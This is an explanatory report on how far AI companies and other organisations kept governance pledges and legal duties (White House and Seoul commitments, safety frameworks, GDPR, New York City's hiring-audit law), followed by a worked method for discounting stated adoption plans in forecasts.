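Most figures on AI governance so far come from what companies say about themselves. For some public pledges and legal duties, outsiders have instead looked for evidence that companies did what they promised or were required to do, such as publishing a safety policy or posting an audit. These outsiders don't have to trust a company's answer, but they can see only what the company has made public, and they have to decide what the pledge or law meant.

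### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The wording was often vague. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying what would count as doing so.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%) and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors. Forecasters who ask whether a company will keep such a promise should therefore expect disputes about the answer.

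The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) | 35% |
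| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting them, while its detailed results give 23%. The lower average counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, as zero, and the higher one gives it full marks. Of the 16 companies, 11 scored zero if Palantir is included and 10 if it is not.

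### What a score of 53% means

Companies scored zero if the researchers found no public evidence, so the 53% may understate what they did, by an amount that depends on the promise. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, so a zero on that commitment is weak evidence that it did nothing. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment probably had no suitable scheme. The 64% for public reporting is the easiest to interpret, because the promise was to publish, and a missing document means that the company didn't do so.

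Other choices made the scores higher. Eight companies received all four points for marking AI-generated content because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Leaving out those 32 points lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Companies also earned points for things they would have done without any pledge. All 16 had described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know.

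Whether a pledge caused companies to act matters a great deal when using the 53% to predict whether they will keep a new pledge, especially one that asks for something they aren't already doing. It doesn't matter when forecasting only how many companies will have a practice. Two of the information-sharing indicators give an idea of how much results can vary with what a pledge asks for. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

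The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Apple signed only five months before the study ended. The type of company seems to predict the score better than the signing date, so the gap between the July and September groups is weak evidence that the most committed companies signed first. The July group consisted of Inflection and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The six members averaged 74%, but Inflection scored 37%, less than the September average. Some of the promises also suited the large developers better, because several of the other signatories hardly develop models of their own.

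Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who applied a looser standard, judged the companies more favorably. In July 2024, he thought that most were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid people for reporting flaws, but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft full marks for the commitment on reporting flaws, and gave Google and Meta half marks.

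Companies can judge their own compliance more generously than outside researchers do. Salesforce cited its reward scheme as evidence that it had kept its promise, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point.

### The Seoul commitments

The next set of pledges is easier to check because the companies promised to publish a document by a fixed date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. The frameworks were to explain how the companies would identify and manage severe risks from their most advanced models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

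A watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), graded all 16 companies just after the deadline. Anthropic's B− was the highest grade, and six companies received an F. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the group's tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The conversion rate at the deadline was therefore 38% if only full compliance counts, or 63% if partial compliance counts too.

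Four more companies joined after the summit. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March 2025, although xAI's was still a draft. The UK government added the last companies to the official list in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the deadline, so some of the late signatories may have had little time to prepare.

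But the companies that missed the deadline still had not published frameworks after nine more months. When METR updated its report in December 2025, it listed the same 12 companies with frameworks as before. Symbolic commitments may still lead to real action eventually.

The 60% also includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks when they signed. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven (54%) had published one by March 2025.

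A looser or stricter definition of a safety framework changes the result more than the extra time did. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not count either as a framework for severe risks. METR's December report also records what each of the 12 frameworks contains:

| What counts as keeping the promise | Companies | Share of the 20 signatories |
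|---|---|---|
| Any related document, including IBM's and Samsung's | 14 | 70% |
| A framework for managing severe risks | 12 | 60% |
| A framework that says which AI abilities would require new safeguards | 9 | 45% |
| A framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 | 30% |

The last row is closest to what the companies agreed to in Seoul, and its share is half that of the second row. A question such as "Will the company publish a safety framework?" would have resolved yes for twice as many companies as one about the framework's main promise.

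### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

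These scores are low partly because SaferAI used a standard it calls aspirational. It is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where the best provisions would score 75% and the median was 20%. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies can't easily claim that nobody knows how to set up these roles. Yet seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

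Many of the promises would be hard to use in a forecast because companies often said only that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate". Magic, for example, wrote that outside advisers would "potentially" be involved.

SaferAI's scores measure companies' promises, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly while managing risks carefully in private. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety tests, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on them. Its draft framework had also set specific limits for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August 2025, no longer contained them.

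### When a company revises its pledge

xAI's missing limits are an example of an outcome that a simple count of kept and broken promises leaves out. A company can change a pledge before anyone is able to say whether it kept it.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It set out stricter safeguards for more capable models and implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not put them in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version without this commitment. Some of the stricter safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry.

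Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds; governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness; and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. One executive also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

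Whether this was a broken promise is disputed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that from its second version on, the old policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without similar safeguards. The first version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest revision to a commitment the company would not have followed. They also accept that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was.

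Anthropic did carry out part of the policy. In May 2025, it introduced the next level of safeguards because it could not rule out that a new model had reached the relevant threshold, and the 2026 revision keeps those safeguards. Anthropic had defined that level in detail in advance but left the later levels largely undefined. This is only one company, but its record fits the prediction that specific, near-term plans are more reliable than vague, distant ones.

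The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this as one of the arguments for the change. Any conditional pledge has the same weakness if the company itself decides whether the condition has been met, because the company can keep the pledge by never finding that it applies.

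Other companies have weakened their frameworks with less explanation. SaferAI compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's. xAI's February 2025 draft committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August the company said only that it "may" give such experts access to certain documents. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Neither company published a clear justification for these changes. Their practices may not have changed, but outsiders now have fewer specific commitments to check them against.

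Companies revise their AI policies often enough that forecasters should expect it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, ending with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. None of the first eight lasted more than 13 months. Anyone making a two-year forecast about such a policy should therefore specify which version they mean and what happens to the forecast if the company changes the text. A pledge revised before it was due is best recorded as a separate result. Counting revisions as failures would penalise companies that correct a bad rule, while leaving them out would make the remaining pledges look more reliable than they were, as missing outcomes do for emissions targets.

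### Readiness for the GDPR

A company can underestimate the work that a law requires, even though it can't rewrite the law as it can a pledge. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gave companies two years to prepare before it took effect on 25 May 2018.

Before the GDPR deadline, 78% of executives surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini expected their organisation to be prepared in time. *Championing Data Protection and Privacy* (Capgemini, 2019) reported that, a year after the deadline, 28% said their organisation complied. At most 36% of the expectations came true (28/78), and only if every compliant organisation had expected to be ready.

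That figure may be too harsh. Another 30% of organisations said in 2019 that they were close to compliance, and some executives who had expected to be "prepared" may have meant something similar. Counting these organisations as successes would raise the rate to 74%. The law also requires companies to keep their records and practices up to date, so a careful lawyer may hesitate to say that a company fully complies. Capgemini also sells compliance advice, so it may benefit from reporting a low rate.

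Companies that had missed the deadline remained optimistic. TrustArc (2018), which sells privacy software, reported in *GDPR Compliance Status* that 20% of companies considered themselves compliant soon after the law took effect, and 74% expected to be by the end of 2018. Capgemini surveyed a different sample, but its finding that 28% were compliant in 2019 suggests that many of these companies were late again.

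*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019), which followed popular websites in all the EU countries, found that the deadline quickly changed what visitors saw. The share of sites with a notice about cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors, rose from 46% in January 2018 to 62% after the deadline.

Far fewer sites designed the notices properly. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five common consent tools. Only 12% met three minimum conditions: visitors had to give consent explicitly, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. Cookie notices are a small part of the GDPR, and the two studies covered different sites. Still, a forecaster who correctly predicted that most sites would respond to the law by adding a notice would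 probably have been badly wrong to predict that most would obtain valid consent.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires practices that are closer to the AI governance companies plan. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or heavily influence hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

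In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%).

The low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose managers also read the applications may conclude that the law doesn't apply. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no duty to post one. The compliance rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did.

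The audits that employers did post may also be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the posted audits reported higher ratios. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover its tool, or to stop using it.

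Later evidence suggests that some of the silence was non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that an algorithm has rejected them, and it received only two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

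An employer that expected this level of enforcement had little to fear from ignoring the law, so the existence of a fine was weak evidence that employers would comply.

Employers that posted no audit count the same in a forecast of posted audits, whether they were exempt or disobedient. A forecaster would have needed to predict how many employers would consider themselves covered. A survey that asked only whether they planned to comply would not have helped, because every employer in the study could have answered yes, including those that believed they didn't have to do anything.

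### When lawmakers move the deadline

Lawmakers can also make a company's plan to comply irrelevant by postponing the deadline. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and arranging for human oversight. Most were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

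Suppose a survey in 2025 had found that 60% of the companies affected planned to meet the requirements by August 2026. Suppose also that 70% of them would have done so under the original deadline, but only 15% would do so without it (all three numbers are invented). Leaving aside companies with no plans, the share that complies by August 2026 is

0.60 × 70% = 42% if the deadline holds, and 0.60 × 15% = 9% if it moves.

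A forecaster who had put the chance of a postponement at 40% would have predicted 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 9% ≈ 29%. This is the correct average, but a postponement affects all the companies at once, so the true share would never be close to 29%. Giving both forecasts and the chance of a postponement is more useful. That chance was worth watching because the European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025.

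A postponement also makes the result misleading for later forecasts. In the example, only 15% of planners carried out their plans, but most of the others had good reason to wait, especially if the technical standards they needed weren't ready. That 15% is therefore a poor guide to compliance with a law whose deadline is likely to hold. Many of the other 85% may still comply by the new deadline.

Repeated delays could also make the next deadline less effective. New York City postponed enforcement of its hiring law by about six months. Companies that prepared on time for a deadline that was then postponed may wait longer next time. A survey would not show this if they still said they planned to comply.

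### The state laws that apply from 2027

Several American states have made the voluntary safety framework a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from 1 January 2027, and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million in New York, according to Zhang and colleagues, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027.

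The results of these laws can be compared with those of the Seoul commitments, under which 60% of companies published a framework. The comparison has to track the same companies, because the laws apply only to large developers, and some of the Seoul signatories are small or do little business in the United States. Most of the large American developers already have a framework. If nearly all of them have one in 2027, the laws may have had little to do with it, and a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate. Companies that the laws cover and that had not published a framework before would give better evidence of the laws' effect.

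The content of the frameworks could change more than their number. A developer that can be fined for violating its own framework has a reason to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely. SaferAI notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation under the California law. Researchers could test whether the commitments weaken by scoring the 2027 frameworks on the same 65 criteria and comparing the scores with those of earlier versions.

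Outsiders will not be able to tell whether a developer that reports no incidents had none, missed them, or decided they were not serious enough to report. The missing audits in New York City pose the same problem.

Illinois may provide better evidence from 2028, when large developers will need an independent audit every year. Its law is the first state law to require this, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it kept its promises, which the researchers who scored the White House and Seoul pledges could not do. These dates could also change. Overriding the state laws would generally take an act of Congress, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a forecast for 2028 should include some chance that Congress passes one.

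## How to discount a stated plan in a forecast

A forecast of how many companies will have an AI policy or certificate should usually start from the share that have one now and add a small part of the share that plan one. The size of that part depends on the practice, the time allowed and who ran the survey. Market researchers and project planners have faced the same problem for decades and have enough data on outcomes to show which corrections work.

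### Corrections from market research

In 1979 the marketing researcher Donald Morrison modelled the gap between what people say they will buy and what they buy. Individual answers contain random error, and people's plans change when a car breaks down or their income rises. A whole sample can also lean in one direction, and a forecaster can measure that lean after the first year's purchases. Armstrong and colleagues turned the model into a forecasting rule:

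share that will buy = average stated intention this year − last year's overestimate.

In seven sets of forecasts for cars and wireless phone service, the rule's average error was between 55% and 97% of the error from assuming no change. A later version by Albert Bemmaor, which applies separate corrections to people with and without plans, did at least as well in every set. The best form of the correction depends on the product. When Kalwani and Silk applied Morrison's model to several sets of data in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* (1982), a single straight-line correction suited durable goods but not packaged goods.

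Data from Sun and Morwitz allow a simple test of the rule. They surveyed American households about cars in late 1988 and late 1989, and about personal computers in January 1986 and January 1987. They used the data to model individual households in more detail, so the forecasts in this table are not theirs.

| | Cars | Personal computers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to buy within a year, first survey | 9.87% | 21.49% |
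| Bought | 5.01% | 12.20% |
| Intended to buy within a year, second survey | 9.54% | 22.64% |
| Forecast from the rule | 4.68% | 13.35% |
| Forecast of no change | 5.01% | 12.20% |
| Bought | 5.13% | 12.09% |

A forecast that took the second survey at face value would have missed by more than four points for cars and ten for computers. Using the rule to correct the survey's bias removed most of that error, but assuming no change was still more accurate for both products.

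An earlier study of American car and house sales had found that past sales predicted better than buying plans. Armstrong and colleagues applied each study's methods to the other's data, and the results for each dataset stayed the same. They suspect the difference comes from survey design. They had data on the same people's plans and later purchases, while the earlier study compared industry sales totals with the plans of about 3,000 households a month, who could answer only yes, no or maybe.

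Most forecasts of AI governance resemble the study in which stated plans failed to predict adoption. They usually rely on yes-or-no answers about plans and measure the outcome in a different sample. That is a reason to give the plans little weight unless someone has followed the same companies over time.

Economists use a similar correction when they ask what people would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner river. If 60% say they would pay $10 but only 30% of a comparable group pay when the money is real, economists halve the share of yes answers in later hypothetical surveys. They can instead count a yes only if the respondent is very sure of it. Both corrections need a comparison with real payments, and a ratio found for one good may be wrong for another. A governance survey could easily copy the second approach by asking respondents who report a plan how certain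 they are.

### Reference-class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that planners concentrate on the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. They proposed starting from the record of similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, describes the first practical use of this method, which was to estimate the costs of British transport projects such as the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail railway. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he found that cost and demand forecasts had not become more accurate in decades, despite claims of better models and data.

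*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found information technology projects ran over budget by 73% on average. Applying that average to a similar project with a budget of $10 million gives a forecast cost of about $17.3 million. A planner who wants a smaller chance of overspending can use a higher point in the distribution of past overruns instead of the average.

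Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference class forecasting and found that it usually improved accuracy. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that it predicted both cost and time better than the most common traditional methods, but that this advantage depended on choosing past projects that were similar enough. Among 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the best forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models did better afterwards. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found no pressing need for it, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.

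Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003, according to Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Park found substantial benefits, particularly for highways. Some researchers dispute the theory behind the method and blame overruns more on complexity and honest error than on optimism. A forecaster can use the average overrun without settling that dispute, as long as the causes of overruns haven't changed.

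Heavy discounting can also cause mistakes. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some good projects as well as some bad ones. Similarly, a governance forecaster who dismisses every plan could miss a practice that is about to spread.

### Writing the question and choosing a starting point

The procedure has seven steps, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose that in January 2027 a software seller reports that 46% of companies with at least 100 employees assess the impact of their AI systems, and that another 24% plan to start within a year. In January 2026, the seller found that 40% did so, while a national statistics agency asked the same question of a random sample of companies that size and found 25%. The agency will ask again in January 2028.

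Step 1 is to write a question that someone else could settle, such as "What share of companies with at least 100 employees will tell the statistics agency in January 2028 that they carry out AI impact assessments?" This specifies the companies, the practice, the date and the resolution source. The question should also include a rule for resolving it if the agency cancels the survey or changes the wording, as the Census Bureau did with its AI question.

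The forecaster then has to adjust for any difference between the plan in the survey and the practice in the forecast question. If the seller had asked whether companies planned to "explore" impact assessments, the 24% would include companies that could fulfill their plan by holding one meeting. If the forecaster can't tell how many of the companies with a plan mean the practice in the question, they should lower the planned share at this stage and write down the reason, so that they don't make the same deduction again later under another name.

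Step 2 is to start from the last measured share and its trend. The seller's figure rose by six points in a year. Armstrong and colleagues added only half of the past trend to their baseline forecasts, which is the same as averaging a forecast of no change with one that continues the trend. Halving the trend rarely does much harm, but it didn't help much in their data. For wireless service, it reduced the error of a no-change forecast by only 3% or 4%.

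### Correcting the survey's level

Step 3 is to correct the seller's 46%, because in January 2026 the agency's survey found a share 15 points lower than the seller's survey did. Subtracting 15 points would work well enough for 46%, but it would turn a reported 10% into −5%. Making the correction in log-odds keeps the result between 0% and 100%.

The odds of a share are the share divided by the remainder, so 40% has odds of 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

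log-odds = ln(share / (1 − share)).

The seller's 40% has log-odds of −0.41, and the agency's 25% has log-odds of −1.10. The correction is the difference, −0.69, which halves the odds. The seller's latest figure of 46% has log-odds of −0.16, and adding the correction gives −0.85. That converts back to odds of 0.43 and a share of 0.43/1.43, or 30%.

The corrected share rose from 25% to 30% in a year. Adding half of that rise to 30% gives a first forecast of 32.5% for January 2028.

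The planned share needs the same correction, because a sample with too many keen companies probably has too many planners. In the seller's survey, 70% either have the practice or plan it. Halving the odds turns 70% into 54%, and subtracting the corrected 30% that already have the practice leaves 24% planning it. This matches the survey's planned share only because two biases happened to cancel. The sample had too many keen companies, which raised the share, and too few that still needed to start, which lowered it.

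The change in the Census Bureau's AI question allows a test of the log-odds correction on real data. The new wording raised the national figure from 10% to 17%, a shift of 0.61 in log-odds. Applying that shift to the old figures of 5% for manufacturing and 23% for professional services predicts 9% and 35%. The new survey found 12% and 33%. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would have given 8.5% and 39%, which is worse, while adding seven points would have given 12% and 30%, which is slightly better than the log-odds correction. The main reason to use log-odds is that the correction still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%, where many governance figures lie. No formula can correct for a difference between industries that the forecaster doesn't know about.

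### Adding part of the planned share

Step 4 is to multiply the planned share by a net yield, which is the rise in the share of companies using a practice divided by the share that had planned to adopt it. The closest past case to the example is impact assessments in the Australian index, which had a net yield of 18% over 12 months, compared with 2% for the average practice in that index.

One case is a weak basis for a forecast, but an average over very different practices may also mislead. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a study of 52 projects. A narrow reference class resembles the new project more closely but contains fewer cases, so its average is less reliable. Kahneman and Tversky's solution was to pull the specific estimate towards the broader average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and a simple version is

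shrunk net yield = (n × nearest yield + k × broader yield) / (n + k),

where n is the number of cases in the nearest class and k is the number of cases that the broader average is worth. If chance explains most of the differences between cases, k should be large. If the differences are mostly real, it should be small.

The Australian data allow a rough estimate of k. The changes in the 38 practices between 2024 and 2025 had a variance of about 15 (in squared percentage points). Sampling error would have produced about 9 of that even if every practice had really changed by the same amount, which leaves about 6 for real differences. Dividing 9 by 6 gives k = 1.5. With one nearby case, the net yield for impact assessments becomes

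(1 × 18% + 1.5 × 2%) / (1 + 1.5) = 21% / 2.5 = 8.4%.

Multiplying this by the 24% that plan to start adds two points to the current 30%, for a forecast of 32%. The trend forecast was 32.5%. Adding the two rises together would count many companies twice, because companies carrying out their plans are also part of the trend. It is better to average the two forecasts, which gives about 32%. Averaging also improved Armstrong and colleagues' sales forecasts. In a study that Cantarelli and colleagues cite, combining a reference class with a statistical model beat using either one alone, although that study used simulated decisions.

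A forecaster may have good reason to use a higher yield when a plan meets the conditions that Armstrong and colleagues list for plans worth using. Among other things, the respondent should be the one who makes the decision, be able to carry it out and be unlikely to learn anything that would change it. A chief executive who has signed a contract for an assessment next month meets all of these conditions, but a compliance manager who hopes for a certificate in two years meets hardly any.

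### Delay and moved deadlines

Step 5 is to check that the yield covers the same length of time as the forecast. The Australian yields include only what organisations had in place after about a year, so they already exclude plans that were running late. Discounting further for delay would count that delay twice.

A forecaster who has to estimate the delay separately can get a rough idea of its size from construction projects. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. A 12-month project with a 23% overrun takes almost 15 months, so a company that starts 14 months before the deadline would miss it. Writing an AI policy is much simpler than building a dam, but getting a certificate, like construction, depends on outside firms and on work that has to happen in order.

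Plans for the near future need less of a discount. In Sun and Morwitz's first computer survey, 7.5% of households intended to buy within six months, and 6.7% did. Another 14.0% intended to buy in the following six months, but only 5.5% of households bought in that period. The pattern was almost the same a year later. Some buyers had no plan to buy, so these figures don't show what share of plans were carried out, but the difference is large enough to take into account.

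When a law sets a deadline, forecasters should publish two forecasts, one for the deadline holding and one for lawmakers moving it, with the probability of each outcome. Suppose a law required impact assessments from December 2027 and would raise the net yield in the example to 60%. The forecast would be 44% if the deadline held and would stay at 32% if lawmakers moved it, as they did with the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The rest of the example assumes no such law.

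### Setting a range

Step 6 is to give a range wide enough to reflect how often such forecasts are wrong. In the Australian index, 34 of the 38 practices changed by five points or less in a year, so 27% is a reasonable lower end. The upper end should be further away, because some practices spread quickly. In ISACA's polls, the share of organisations with a formal AI policy rose by 13 points in one year, and the same rise would take impact assessments in the example from 30% to 43%. A range of 27% to 43% should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, though that figure is a judgement.

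If no company drops the practice, the later share under Manski's limits is between 42% (the current 30% plus half of the planners) and 77% (the current 30%, all of the planners and half of the other companies). A forecaster who gets a figure above 77% should check for a mistake.

The forecast of 32% is below Manski's lower limit, which is not necessarily a mistake. The forecaster expects that most planners were too optimistic or didn't mean much by their answer. The Australian results support this, although they come from one country and one year. A forecaster without such evidence would have no good reason to go so low.

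### Scoring the forecast

Step 7 is to compare the forecast with persistence, which assumes that the share won't change. Armstrong and colleagues divide one average miss by the other:

relative absolute error = average miss of the forecast / average miss of persistence.

A ratio below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than persistence. Suppose the agency finds 36% in January 2028. The forecast of 32% missed by four points and persistence, at 30%, missed by six, so the ratio is 0.67. Taking the plans at face value would have given a forecast of 54%, which would have missed by 18 points, for a ratio of 3.

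The range should be scored separately, with a penalty for width, because otherwise a forecaster could score well by making it very wide. For an 80% range, one standard rule adds the width in percentage points to ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the range, and lower scores are better. If the outcome is 36%, the range of 27% to 43% scores 16, while a narrower range of 30% to 34% scores 4 + 10 × 2 = 24.

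For a yes/no question, such as whether a supplier will be certified by a given date, forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If the supplier isn't certified by then, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 100% scores 1. Judging a forecaster's skill with any of these scoring rules takes many forecasts, preferably about practices and companies that don't all depend on the same events.

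### A back-test on 38 Australian practices

A forecaster could have predicted the Australian index's 2025 results from Fifth Quadrant's 2024 report by adding all, some or none of the share planning each practice to the share that already had it. In 2024, 28% used tools to reduce bias and 25% planned to. Counting all the plans gives a forecast of 53%, counting half gives 40.5%, and counting none gives 28%. The actual share in Fifth Quadrant's 2025 index was 39%.

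Repeating this for every practice gives the following results. They are a new calculation from the published percentages and not Fifth Quadrant's own.

| Share of plans counted | Average miss, in points | Relative absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| Half | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| A tenth | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| None (persistence) | 3.1 | 1.0 |

Counting half of the plans did more than three times as badly as ignoring them and assuming that adoption stays the same. Half would be a natural discount to choose, because psychologists have found that people carry out about half of their intentions. But it did better than ignoring the plans for only five practices: tools to reduce bias, governance committees, monitoring outcomes, best-practice guidelines and reviewing training data for bias.

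Persistence left little room for improvement. Even a forecaster who knew the true 2025 shares would have missed the published figures by about 1.8 points on average, because each published figure comes from a sample of 418 organisations. The difference between persistence and counting a tenth of the plans is too small to mean much.

The results for the 38 practices are also closer to one test than to 38 separate ones, because the same organisations answered all the questions. Anything unusual about either sample therefore affected every practice at once. The test covers only 12 months, which may be too short for a company that had to find a budget before acting on its plan.

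ISACA's polls show the danger of always forecasting no change (persistence). The share of organisations with a formal AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, so persistence would have missed by ten points. Adding half of the previous year's 13-point rise would have given 34.5%, a miss of 3.5 points. But this adjustment helps only after a trend has begun. A year earlier, when the share rose from 15% to 28%, adding half of the preceding five-point rise would still have missed by more than ten points.

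Official surveys of AI use are another exception. In the four American comparisons, a forecaster who ignored all plans because of the Australian index would have done worse on average than one who assumed businesses would carry out their plans. No single discount works for all plans, whether to write a policy, conduct an impact assessment or use AI software.

### Working through the 76%

For example, A-LIGN found in January 2025 that 76% of respondents planned to pursue an AI audit or certification within two years. A forecaster might turn this into a question with a clear answer, such as "What share of companies like A-LIGN's respondents will hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 31 January 2027?"

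A forecaster in January 2025 would have started from almost 0%, because the standard was only about a year old, and would have had no trend. Two assumptions give the rest of the forecast:

- The share planning this particular certificate was 56%, the figure that A-LIGN later reported for the UK and Ireland. The other planners wanted a different kind of audit.
- The net yield over two years would be between 2%, the average for the Australian practices after one year, and 40%, close to the minimum for formal policies after three. A middle value of 10% is a judgement, on the grounds that a certificate is harder to get than a policy.

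Multiplying 56% by these yields gives 1%, 6% and 22%. All three are below 38%, Manski's lower limit for the original figure, but that limit doesn't apply here because a company can carry out a plan to "pursue" certification without being certified.

The number of existing certificates suggests a lower answer. An industry estimate puts the worldwide total at about 350. If the total is between 350 and 1,500 by the end of January 2027, that is 0.4% to 1.6% of the number of ISO/IEC 27001 security certificates. A-LIGN's respondents were probably more interested in AI audits than the average holder of a security certificate. If they were two to six times as likely to get certified, the share of respondents with a certificate would be between about 1% and 9%, and 3% is a sensible single forecast.

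The numbers 1,500, two and six are guesses that someone with access to certifiers' records could replace. The early forecast of 6% was probably too high, but it would still have been far closer than 76%.

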